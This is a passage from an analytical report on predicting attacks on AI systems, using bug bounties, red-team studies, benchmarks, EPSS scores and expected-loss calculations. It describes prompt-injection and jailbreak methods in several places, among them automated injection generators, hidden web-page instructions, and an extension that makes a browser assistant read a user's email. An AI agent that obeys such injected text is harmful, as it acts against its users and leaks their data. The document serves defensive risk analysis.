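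The rule partly explains the case of the activist with the stolen keys. Free computing and capable agents let one person attack 42 organisations, as a fall in costs would suggest. The rule explains the choice of targets less well, because someone ranking victims by the price of their data would probably have put airlines and banks well above political parties. Election dates may be a better guide to what political offenders will do than the price of stolen data. Anthropic notes that several of the influence campaigns it found were timed to national elections, and one operator in Kenya was already preparing posts for the 2027 vote.

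## What bug bounties and red teams show about real attackers

Companies also learn about attacks from bug bounties and red teams. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report weaknesses in its products. A red team is a group of people, or sometimes a program, that a company employs or invites to attack its systems. Both find working attacks, often long before any criminal tries them. But bounty hunters and red teams don't choose attacks for the same reasons criminals do, so the attacks they find aren't necessarily the ones criminals will try next.

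### What a tester gains and risks

A criminal attempts an attack if N(pG − c − qS) − F > V. Most of these terms change when the attacker is a tester:

| Term | Criminal | Bounty hunter | Red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, targets | Many victims, or one rich one | Usually one demonstration | The tasks the defender sets |
| p, chance of success | Completing the whole crime | Getting the company to accept the report | Making the model misbehave in a test |
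| G, gain per success | Whatever is left after paying the money mules | A reward from a price list | A salary, a prize or a high score |
| c and F, costs | The criminal's own time and money | The hunter's own time and money | Mostly the defender's budget |
| qS, expected punishment | A ban or arrest | Almost none, if the hunter obeys the rules | None |
| V, best alternative | Another crime, or a job | Another company's bounty | Hardly relevant, since attacking is the job |

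Google's AI bounty pays up to $15,000 for showing that an attacker could steal sensitive data, according to Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000*. In the earlier example of theft through planted web pages, each set of data was worth $50, so a thief would need 300 successful thefts to match the maximum bounty. The thief would also need a buyer, while a bounty hunter can take data from a test account and write a report.

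But the hunter may need a much more reliable method than the thief. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, and its rules require an attacker's text to hijack the victim's agent at least 50% of the time. The thief in the example broke even at a success rate of 0.14%. A method that worked on 5% of visits would bring the thief $250,000 but earn no bounty.

A red team gets paid even if no criminal would want what it breaks into. Its success rate estimates p for someone with the same skill, time and access, but provides no information about G or V.

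Bounties may also change what criminals do, because they offer an alternative to crime and so add to V. Someone who finds a way into an AI assistant can report it instead of selling it. Some people may do both. One extortionist in Anthropic's threat report claimed to have collected rewards from two companies that the group had broken into.

### What companies pay for

Google launched its dedicated AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope, but an indirect prompt injection still qualifies if it has a serious effect, such as opening a smart lock through Google Home. The basic reward is up to $20,000 for reporting a flaw that lets an attacker make one of Google's main products take harmful actions, up to $5,000 for one that enables phishing or model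 theft, and less for one that allows unauthorised use.

These prices seem to reflect the harm to Google and its users, which may differ from an attacker's gain. For example, unauthorised use is near the bottom of the list, but programmers used Chipotle's chatbot to get free computing.

OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks too, including those that only make a model swear or repeat what a search engine would find. It pays up to $7,500 per report, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks in separate campaigns. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which ran from April to June, offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got past the model's safeguards on five biology questions.

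Public bounty data contain few jailbreaks, although forum users were trying hard to jailbreak hosted models in the same months. An analyst who relied only on the bounty data might conclude that people had lost interest in jailbreaking.

Invitations to events also affect bug bounty data. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts AI-related payments at $890,000, at most about 5% of the total. One invitation-only event in Tokyo that April produced more than 70 AI reports and over $400,000 in rewards. A monthly chart of reports would show an April spike unrelated to criminal activity.

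### Why reports can rise when attacks don't

HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, counted 1,121 programmes that included AI in 2025, 270% more than the year before. Valid reports about AI rose by 210%, so the average programme received about 16% fewer of them than in 2024.

Valid reports of prompt injection rose by 540% in total and by about 73% per programme, but bug hunters were also looking harder for it. In HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026*, 82% of the researchers surveyed were developing skills in prompt injection, and total rewards for AI weaknesses had risen by 339%.

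A year later, HackerOne (2026) reported that valid AI reports had risen by 222% in two years. If HackerOne counted them the same way both times, they rose by only about 4% in the second year. So hunters' reports may have levelled off just as intruders started stealing keys by prompt injection.

Reports of leaked system prompts, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model, grew 557% in two years, faster than any other type of AI report. These leaks are easy to demonstrate, but a criminal could seldom sell a leaked prompt unless the developer had left something like a key in it.

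Language models have also made reports very cheap to write. Elastic, a software company, received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. The attacker's rule predicts something like this increase. HackerOne's programmes paid $89.1 million over a year in which they received 92,194 valid reports, an average of about $970 each. If a model can produce a report for $1, sending it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a reward is above roughly 0.1%, so people have a reason to send reports they know are probably wrong.

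*Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme in October 2026. Automated submissions had risen sharply, and Google said many were invalid. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague says that reports to HackerOne rose by 76% in a year but the valid share held steady, so the increase there included many real weaknesses. One possible reason for the difference is that anyone can give a model open-source code to read.

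Companies can also change the number of reports by changing what they pay. In May 2026 Google raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) explains that Google wanted hunters to focus on complex flaws that AI was less able to find. Google had also cut its Chrome rewards, but in October it reversed some of the cuts and quadrupled the basic rate for errors in how the browser handles memory (Kovacs, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, 2026). If reports of such errors rise over the following winter, the obvious explanation will be the higher reward, which does not change how much a spy would value a working Chrome exploit.

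In ordinary software, just 1% of the weaknesses found with AI were known to have been exploited in attacks, according to a July figure in Poireault (2026), *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck, cited in the same article, thought AI was helping research more than exploitation for the time being. The share could still grow, since Allodi found that exploits can take many months to reach criminals' kits.

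### The same attack thousands of times

Red teams nearly always succeed. Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a 2023 prompt-injection contest that collected over 600,000 attacks, and has since built a community of more than 50,000 people who test models. Schulhoff claims in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that over 2,000 automated red-teaming systems exist and that almost all of them work against any model.

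News that a red team has broken a product may be almost useless for predicting crime, because a red team could break a product that no criminal would bother to attack. How long the attack took and which methods worked might be more informative. But even a large collection of successful attacks may contain very few methods.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) compared two programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, that learn by trial and error to write prompt injections. Each attempt scores 1 if the agent obeys the injected text and 0 if it doesn't, and the program becomes more likely to write text that scored better than the other attempts in the same batch. Both programs attacked a small Qwen model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

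The researchers trained one copy of the model to resist PISmith's attacks and another to resist RL-Hammer's, then tried three unfamiliar kinds of attack on each copy. They repeated this with a small Llama model, and with a second training method in which the model imitates examples of correct behaviour. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks worked.

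| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trial and error | 11 | 19 |
| Llama, trial and error | 10 | 11 |
| Llama, imitation | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen, imitation | 6 | 5 |

The larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only one of the gaps is bigger than two tasks. This is weak evidence that more attacks make a defence worse, and better evidence that collecting more doesn't reliably help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected model on them, so the rates don't show how often attacks would succeed on ordinary tasks.

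The likely explanation is that the programs repeat a trick that works. A program rewarded only for success gets no extra reward for finding a second trick. Both programs had rules to encourage variety, but the rules measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its rule by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To check this, He and colleagues used a language model to describe how each successful attack had redirected the agent. They reduced the descriptions to a list of basic strategies and scored how well that list explained a family of attacks neither program had seen, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). RL-Hammer's score soon levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stagnated or fell. The researchers then built a program of their own with an extra reward:

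extra reward = success × (1 − how well known strategies explain the attack)

Success is again scored as 1 or 0, so a reworded version of an old attack scores close to 0. This program's scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77. Attacks succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks against agents trained on the program's attacks with an improved training method.

Like RL-Hammer, mass attackers get no extra reward for originality. Real attempts are also repetitive, so repetition alone doesn't make red-team data unrealistic. But the trick a program ends up repeating probably depends on its starting point and on the model it attacks, and criminals may settle on a different one. A company that has collected 7,000 successful attacks therefore can't infer from the most common one what to expect from criminals.

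Training an agent to resist attacks that nobody will attempt can also make it less useful without protecting its users. The Llama agents trained by imitation resisted attacks better than the other Llama versions in the table, but they finished only about 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40% before training.

### What public tests leave out

Developers often measure a model's resistance to attacks with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, checked how many kinds of attack the public benchmarks cover. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 research papers, then merged duplicates, leaving 2,521 distinct attacks. One well-known attack appeared under 29 names, so counting names would greatly exaggerate the number of methods.

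Researchers sorted attacks on language models into a grid with 24 cells. The four rows are the attacker's aims (harmful output, control of the system's tools, stolen information and disruption of the service), and the six columns are types of technique. Six public benchmarks covered at most six of the cells. None of them tested disruption, such as making a model generate enormous amounts of text at its owner's expense, although one published attack had increased output length 46-fold.

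The 25% coverage sounds worse than it is, because it gives every cell the same weight. The six covered cells contain about 80% of the attack types on the list. The sorting is also debatable. The researchers filed no attack types under theft of information by indirect injection, even though two of the benchmarks test exactly that. Companies may have private tests that cover more. (Iyer and colleagues work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security.)

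The list's source, research papers, matters more for predicting crime. About 84% of the mentions concern getting past a model's safety training, which reflects researchers' interests. Running up a company's bill gives an attacker nothing to sell, so the attacker's rule predicts few such attempts by people who want money. Some might come from blackmailers, or from people like those who paid attack-for-hire websites to knock a rival offline.

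The grid leaves out keys stolen from published code, because that theft doesn't involve sending anything to a model. A benchmark that covered all 24 cells would still miss one of the most common themes in Anthropic's threat report.

### Simple attackers and generous assumptions

Researchers and attackers had different interests before chatbots too. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that people who attacked machine-learning systems used simple tactics, while researchers studied powerful mathematical ones. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker calculates how small changes to an input would alter the model's answer, then makes the changes that mislead it most. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved such a calculation.

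The researchers also obtained data from a security company's phishing website detector, which had been unsure about 9,000 or so pages in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked closely at a small sample of the others and found tricks that people had used for decades. The project's website has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

This sample includes only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it could have missed a really good attack that made the detector confident a page was harmless. In their presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their evidence on whether real attackers compute gradients: "We cannot prove it (yet)."

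In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector in as few tries as possible. The winning team needed 320 tries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting tries, which leaves out the attacker's time. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in dollars.

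*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reached a similar conclusion. It reviewed published "real-world" cases and noted that academics had carried out some of them without malice, so it was unclear who would want to do the same to cause harm. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients to avoid detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new evidence.

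In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry about six widely studied attacks. All six were possible in practice, but researchers tended to assume that attackers had too much access. For example, they assumed that an outsider could alter a large share of a company's training data or send its model a huge number of queries.

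Events since then support the claim about simple methods fairly well, as hidden text, stolen passwords and unpatched machines keep appearing in reports of real attacks. The criticism about access is less convincing for today's agents. Grosse and colleagues left out people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, and a stranger can reach an email assistant just by sending an email. The attacks in the PIPETTE study used around 250 tries per task, but an attacker could make these on a personal copy of the assistant, so the main limit is their cost.

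AI also lets attackers use advanced methods with little work. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's report had Claude write and debug an exploit in a single session. Attackers may still prefer the easiest method, as Apruzzese and colleagues argued, but defenders can no longer assume that this method will be technically simple.

### Why contest players keep going

Schulhoff says guardrails, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, did not deter contest players, even when bypassing the filters took a bit longer. But forum users became frustrated when their jailbreaks stopped working. Both accounts can be right, because a contest player needs to succeed only once, while a criminal business needs a method that keeps working.

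Suppose it takes ten hours to find a jailbreak. Someone who uses it to win a $25,000 prize earns $2,500 an hour. A romance scammer who makes $300 a week, and whose jailbreaks last four days, has to spend 17.5 hours a week finding new ones. That comes to about $17 an hour, not counting time spent on the victims. Writing the messages by hand or using an open model could easily be a better choice.

Contest players choose to take part, run no legal risk and often enjoy the difficulty, so a stronger filter may make the contest more attractive to them. Contests are therefore a good guide to what a determined hobbyist will do, but scammers don't enjoy being refused, so contest results are a poor guide to how many of them will give up.

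Schulhoff also argues that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is of little use, because the number of possible prompts is a one followed by a million zeros. Nobody should be expected to test that many prompts, but whether the filter deters attackers depends on how much they lose with each attempt. Contestants lose almost nothing, while attackers on a service that bans accounts quickly could soon lose their accounts.

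### Demonstrations that criminals later copied

A company that ignores an attack because only researchers have used it may be unprepared when real attackers try it. Shortly before late January 2026, Schulhoff knew of no seriously damaging case of prompt injection or jailbreaking, but expected that to change as agents improved. By August, Anthropic had recorded an intruder using prompt injection to steal an AI vendor's keys.

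Greshake and others described indirect prompt injection in a 2023 paper. About three years later, by August 2026, criminals were advertising tools for it, and hidden instructions turned up in a phishing campaign that October.

Some phishing kits now include a language model and a working jailbreak, according to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). Buyers don't need the patience of a contest player, so the forum users' frustration may be a poor guide to what fraudsters can do now. Check Point sells security products, though, and the existence of these kits doesn't show how many people use them.

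Other methods spread much faster. Attackers tried to exploit some flaws in LiteLLM, a program for accessing models, within a day of the flaws' publication. They already wanted the keys and computing power behind such programs, so they could profit immediately. Indirect injection was of little use to thieves until companies had agents with access to something worth stealing. The delay between demonstration and attack seems to depend more on whether anyone can make money from a method than on how impressive the demonstration was.

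These examples are a biased sample because all of them are attacks that spread. A fairer test would take the 2,521 attacks that Iyer and colleagues listed and record whether and when a criminal first used each one. This would help estimate how many demonstrated attacks are later attempted, although it would miss attempts that nobody noticed.

### Using test results to make forecasts

Red-team results are most useful for finding out which attacks could succeed. If a skilled team with plenty of time tries a variety of methods and repeatedly fails, most criminals will probably fail too. If the team succeeds, a forecaster still has to ask who would gain from the attack and how.

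Bounties offer some evidence of how quickly people take up a profitable method. Once companies began to pay for AI weaknesses, most of the hunters HackerOne surveyed were learning prompt injection, and when reports became easy to write, Elastic was overwhelmed with them within months. Criminals might react more slowly, since they can't trust their suppliers and don't have a published price list. Still, a forecaster should allow for the possibility that a method will become common within months of someone finding a way to profit from it.

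Bug bounties and red teams can also indicate where to look first. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research demonstrations of attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. In one, Manifold Security showed that any other extension in a user's browser could trigger built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and make it read the user's email. The extension needed six lines of code to imitate a click.

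By the attacker's rule, this attack is more likely than most to be attempted. The fixed cost is tiny, and a criminal who already distributes malicious extensions has a way to reach victims and perhaps a buyer for their data. But each victim must have both extensions installed, which keeps N small, and Anthropic could end the attack by checking that clicks are real. Defenders could look for it first in known malicious extensions. The forecast will have been wrong if none of those extensions has been used to try the attack by the summer of 2027, provided the flaw has remained open and the assistant has had many users.

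## Ranking threats by feasibility, payoff or expected loss

A company with a list of plausible attacks has to decide which to deal with first. It could rank them by how likely they are to succeed, how much they would reward the attacker, or how much the company should expect to lose from them. Each rule has a good argument for it, but the rankings can be quite different.

### The case for feasibility

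A company can test feasibility now, for example by giving a red team a week with its email assistant to find out which attacks work, but it can't test what attackers will choose to do next year.

Attackers' motives can also change faster than developers can fix weaknesses. Researchers described indirect prompt injection in 2023, and developers still had no complete remedy in 2026. By then the resale of model access had given thieves a reason to use prompt injection against AI vendors. A vendor that waited for the motive to appear before redesigning its agents would have started too late.

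Red teams nearly always succeed, so a list of feasible attacks is almost as long as a list of all attacks. Lists of flaws in ordinary software are also too long to show which ones attackers will use. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) counts 237,687 flaws published up to May 2024, of which only 13,807, about 6%, had any record of exploitation. Nobody sees every attack, but even if the true share were three times as high, attackers would have left most flaws alone, as the work-averse model predicts.

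### The case for payoff

Attackers will invest to get something valuable. Brokers have paid millions of dollars for reliable phone exploits because some buyers badly want what is on those phones. A red team's failure to break into a valuable target is only mildly reassuring, because the test measures only what the testers could do in the time they had. Someone with a bigger budget may already be working on the same target. Ranking threats by payoff takes this investment into account.

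If companies ranked threats only by payoff, every company would worry most about the theft of its entire bank balance, however well the bank protects it.

The attacker's payoff can also differ greatly from the defender's loss. Someone who plants a command to delete files gains nothing, but the victim may lose a year's work. A thief might sell customer records for a few thousand dollars and leave the company with millions in legal costs. The attacker's gain helps predict whether an attack will be attempted, but how much is worth spending to prevent it depends on the defender's loss.

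### A worked example

Expected loss combines these considerations:

expected loss = chance of an attempt × chance of success given an attempt × loss from a success

Suppose an online shop has an AI assistant that recommends products and answers customers' questions. The shop worries that sellers will manipulate the assistant's search results, and that someone will steal its customer data or its access to a paid model. The figures are invented and cover one year.

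| Threat | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Attacker's gain | Shop's loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search manipulation | 0.95 | 0.3 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $5,700 |
| Theft of customer data | 0.05 | 0.2 | $50,000 | $2 million | $20,000 |
| Stolen model access | 0.6 | 0.5 | $30,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 |

Stolen access is the most feasible attack, search manipulation pays the attacker best, and data theft would hurt the shop most. Ranking by expected loss puts stolen access first, then data theft, then search manipulation, which differs from the order in every other column.

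The shop shouldn't necessarily fix the threats in that order either, because some safeguards are cheaper than others.

| Threat | Cost of halving the risk | Expected saving | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search manipulation | $1,000 | $2,850 | $2.85 |
| Theft of customer data | $5,000 | $10,000 | $2.00 |
| Stolen model access | $10,000 | $15,000 | $1.50 |

The order has reversed. A shop with $6,000 to spend should deal with search manipulation and data theft, and leave stolen access until it has more money. When safeguards must be bought whole, saving per dollar is only a rough guide. With exactly $10,000 and no other use for it, the shop would save $15,000 by protecting its model access, compared with $12,850 by buying the other two safeguards. All three are worth buying if it can afford them.

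The 5% chance that someone attempts to steal the data is the least certain figure. The shop probably sees search manipulation often enough to count it, but it may never have noticed an attempt at data theft.

| Chance of attempted data theft | Expected loss | Saving from the safeguard | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4,000 | $2,000 | $0.40 |
| 2.5% | $10,000 | $5,000 | $1.00 |
| 5% | $20,000 | $10,000 | $2.00 |
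| 7.5% | $30,000 | $15,000 | $3.00 |
| 20% | $80,000 | $40,000 | $8.00 |

If the chance of the crime is below 2.5%, the safeguard costs more than it saves. Above about 7.1%, it is the first safeguard to buy. These thresholds differ by less than a factor of three, and hardly anyone can estimate the chance of an unprecedented crime that precisely.

It may still be a mistake to spend much on a better estimate. Suppose the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. A shop that buys the safeguard without knowing which is right has an average net saving of $5,000. A shop that knew the answer would buy only in the 9% case, where the net saving is $13,000, so its average would be $6,500. The information is therefore worth at most $1,500, and a consultant would probably charge more.

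### Predicting which software flaws attackers will use

Defenders can look up the estimated chance that a flaw in ordinary software will be attacked. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) scores each published flaw daily from 0 to 1. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* defines the score as the probability that exploitation will be observed in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes the scores for free.

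EPSS began as a model with 16 variables, simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. It was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of a flaw's features into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₆x₁₆))

Each x is a feature of the flaw, and each b is a weight estimated from past attacks. Later versions use machine learning, and version 3 had about 1,500 variables. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the inputs include the software's maker, the flaw's age, words in its description, online mentions and published exploit code. Cyentia Institute's older report, *Prioritization to Prediction*, found that flaws with such code were seven times as likely to be exploited. Security companies such as Fortinet and Cisco supply the records of real attacks used to train the model.

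Before EPSS, defenders mostly ranked flaws by severity, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, a company that repaired every flaw with a severity of 7 or more would repair 50.7% of all flaws and cover 74.6% of those that attackers used in the next 30 days. With EPSS, it could cover about the same share by repairing 6% of flaws. Version 5 followed in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a rise from 0.514 to 0.633 on a measure where a perfect model scores 1 and random guesses score about 0.025.

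Empirical Security develops EPSS, and its test of the system includes some easy predictions. Attackers used most of a given month's exploited flaws the month before as well, so simply predicting that they will use the same flaws again would catch most of them.

*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) set a harder test. It took flaws published between 17 March and 31 December 2025 and selected the 5% that each system scored highest 30 days after publication. It excluded flaws that a US government catalogue already listed as exploited, then checked which of the rest the catalogue added over the following 180 days. Of the 40 flaws added, EPSS's top 5% included 16 and CVSS's included five, while a random 5% would have included about two. For flaws from the first three months of 2026, EPSS caught three of 11 and CVSS four, but so many flaws tied at a severity of 9.8 that the CVSS count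 could have been anywhere from one to five, depending on how ties were broken.

EPSS is therefore an improvement on severity, but a fairly weak guide to new attacks. Neither system had selected 21 of the 40 flaws in the larger test. Scores can also go out of date quickly. One flaw's EPSS score rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% at 30 days.

The model can learn only from attacks that its contributors notice. The security blog SCADA StrangeLove (2025) argues that the model is much worse at predicting quiet, targeted attacks, citing MongoBleed, a flaw with confirmed exploitation and a score close to zero. A high score also doesn't mean that a particular company will be attacked. According to Cyentia Institute, half of all exploited flaws never turned up at more than 0.02% of organisations.

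EPSS also leaves out how much damage a successful attack would do. In the worked example, it would help with the first column, but the shop would have to work out the rest. Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* quotes Anthropic's advice to fix flaws known to have been exploited first, then everything above a chosen EPSS score. This is a sensible way to shorten the list of repairs, but a company may want a lower threshold for the server that holds its customer data.

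### What a version for language models would need

EPSS can score flaws in an AI application's code, because they get catalogue numbers like other software flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists AI gateways, agents and model-building tools among the products attackers exploited. A few prompt injections also have catalogue numbers, and *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses two of them to score the ways an attacker could manipulate a medical assistant. But a new jailbreak or hidden instruction usually has no catalogue number, so EPSS can't score it.

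A version for language models would need consistent names for attacks, since Iyer and colleagues found one attack under 29 names. Each entry should probably specify the attack method, the kind of application and the application's permissions, because the same hidden text can do far more harm to an agent than to a chatbot.

A model that predicts attacks would also need a shared record of attempts. Email security companies, AI developers and researchers with decoys each see different attacks, and they would have to count attempts in the same way over the same period. They should also report methods they looked for and didn't find, because otherwise the model would learn which attacks companies like to publicise.

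The most useful inputs to a forecasting model would probably be whether somebody sells the method as a tool, how many applications are exposed to it, and whether attackers can sell what they steal. Suppose a method has a 1% chance of appearing in an attack next month. If the model estimates that the sale of a tool multiplies the odds by eight, the chance rises to about 7.5% once one goes on sale. These estimates would need frequent updates, because most public jailbreaks stopped working within a week.

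The biggest obstacle is the shortage of examples. EPSS learns from about 12,000 flaws that attackers use every month. If criminals had tried 6% of the 2,521 attacks that Iyer and colleagues listed, there would be about 150 examples. That is far too few for a model with 1,500 variables, but it might be enough for one with five or ten. A first version could forecast the use of 50 named methods each month and be tested against the assumption that attackers will repeat what they did last month.

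### Scoring threats by judgement

Without such data, companies usually ask experts to score threats. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) scores dozens of threats to language-model systems using a method from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The scorer gives each threat eight marks from 0 to 9 for likelihood, covering such things as the attacker's motive, the skill required and how easy the weakness is to find, and four more marks for technical impact. The scorer then averages each set and combines the two averages into a label from low to critical.

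Averaging the likelihood marks gives motive very little weight. Moia and colleagues gave one attack, which disrupts a service through an indirect prompt, marks of 9, 1, 7, 9, 3, 3, 6 and 8. The 1 is for motive and means the attacker has almost nothing to gain, but the average is still 5.75, near the top of the medium range. Raising the motive mark to 9 would add only one point to the average. Under the attacker's rule, an attack with no gain of any kind isn't worth attempting, however easy it is.

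The labels can also contradict the scores. The disruptive attack averages 5.75 for both likelihood and impact, which multiply to 33, and is labeled "medium". An attack on confidential information averages 6.5 for likelihood and 3.75 for impact, which multiply to 24, but it is labeled "high".

Moia and colleagues also scored the threats with CVSS, which has no score for an attacker's motive. Six threats were critical under OWASP's method and none under CVSS. They acknowledge that the scores are partly subjective. They also left out business impact, because it varies between companies, and assumed that each system had the relevant weakness. A company can use their ratings to decide what to investigate, but it would have to add its own losses and test its own system before ranking the threats by expected loss.

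Systems for scoring flaws in ordinary software also produce different rankings. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) cites a comparison of four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft flaws, in which only five appeared in every system's top 100.

Testing what a model can do gives an incomplete measure of risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that evaluators should also ask how often attackers would use a capability and how much harm would result. Attackers are more likely to adopt a capability if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, takes little skill or helps them avoid detection. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and how many more people it enables to carry out attacks.

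Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models could write good phishing emails by 2023, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reports that year. An industry group's count fell suddenly after March 2023, which the group attributed to the closure of Freenom, a company that had given away web addresses. Perhaps the supply of addresses had limited phishers more than the quality of their writing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Herley's argument that some scammers write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of how convincingly a model writes would measure the wrong skill.

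These data come from roughly the first year of ChatGPT. Writing also matters more in some other frauds. The dating studio in Anthropic's report, for example, would have needed many paid writers without a model.

### Multiplying expert estimates

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, go further than labels and estimate damage in dollars:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

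They split the chance of success into steps, much like a crime script. Suppose an extortion group can get into a company by phishing, with a 10% chance, or with a stolen password, with a 20% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. The group then has a 50% chance of copying the data unnoticed and a 20% chance of getting paid, so the whole attack succeeds 2.8% of the time. With 20 groups making five attempts each, there would be 2.8 successes a year. At $500,000 each, the damage is $1.4 million. (These figures are invented.)

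Murray and colleagues first estimate each number for a world without AI, largely from past cases. They then ask experts how the number would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular test problem. Each expert gives a best guess with a low and a high value, discusses it with the others and revises it. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times to estimate how likely the damage is to exceed a given amount.

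This takes experts up to a month of part-time work per scenario. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a security expert, who objected to all three. That is good evidence that the expert would notice a badly wrong number, but it doesn't show that the other nine were right.

The most important simplification in Murray and colleagues' calculations is that a higher chance of success doesn't lead more people to attempt an attack, though they acknowledge that it probably would. If AI doubled the extortionists' chance of success, yearly damage would rise to $2.8 million, or to $5.6 million if the better odds also attracted twice as many groups. The attacker's rule suggests that the increase in attempts could be large, especially for attacks that are just short of profitable.

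One advantage of numerical forecasts is that events can prove them wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no such rise occurs, the model needs revising, whereas a forecast of "significantly" more damage would probably be too vague to disprove.

### A ranking of AI crimes from 2019

One attempt to rank threats is now old enough to compare with what has happened since. In February 2019, the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London held a two-day workshop for 31 people from universities, companies, police and government. They considered crimes that AI might make possible over the following 15 years.

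Small groups sorted the crimes on four grids: harm, criminal profit, achievability and difficulty of defeat. Each grid had few places at the ends and many in the middle, so a group couldn't call everything extreme. The organisers averaged the results, put the four scales on a common footing and scored 18 crimes as follows:

threat = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

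Taking the smaller sum means that a crime ranks high only if it is both serious and practical. However, adding harm to profit mixes the victim's loss with the attacker's motive. A crime with harm of +2 and profit of −2 gets the same total as one with harm of −2 and profit of +2, though criminals would have much more reason to attempt the profitable one.

Faked audio and video came top, and these were the six crimes of greatest concern:

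| Crime | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Faked audio or video of real people | Sellers offered fake nude pictures for $1, but a large dating fraud still hired people for its video calls |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | No well-known attack |
| Tailored phishing | Less than a cent per email, and some criminal kits include a language model |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | Web pages contained destructive instructions, mostly crude, with little evidence of damage |
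| Large-scale blackmail | Researchers showed it was possible on Enron's emails, while known extortionists mostly targeted companies |
| AI-written fake news | Many campaigns, including one with at least 8,913 articles |

The workshop's predictions were most accurate for crimes that involve producing text and pictures, which offenders were already committing by hand. They were less accurate for attacks against machines. For example, a terrorist can still get an ordinary vehicle far more easily than a driverless one, although the participants recognised that driverless attacks would take more skill.

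Some crimes near the bottom of the list have become common. Participants put fake reviews and the manipulation of search rankings in the lowest group, and people now hide instructions in web pages to get this kind of promotion. The score measured concern, and these crimes do little harm each time, so the low ranking isn't really a failed forecast. But a list of the worst threats is a poor guide to the most likely ones. The sale of bogus AI products, in the middle group, has also happened, though in a way the participants may not have expected, when sellers of criminal chatbots cheated other criminals.

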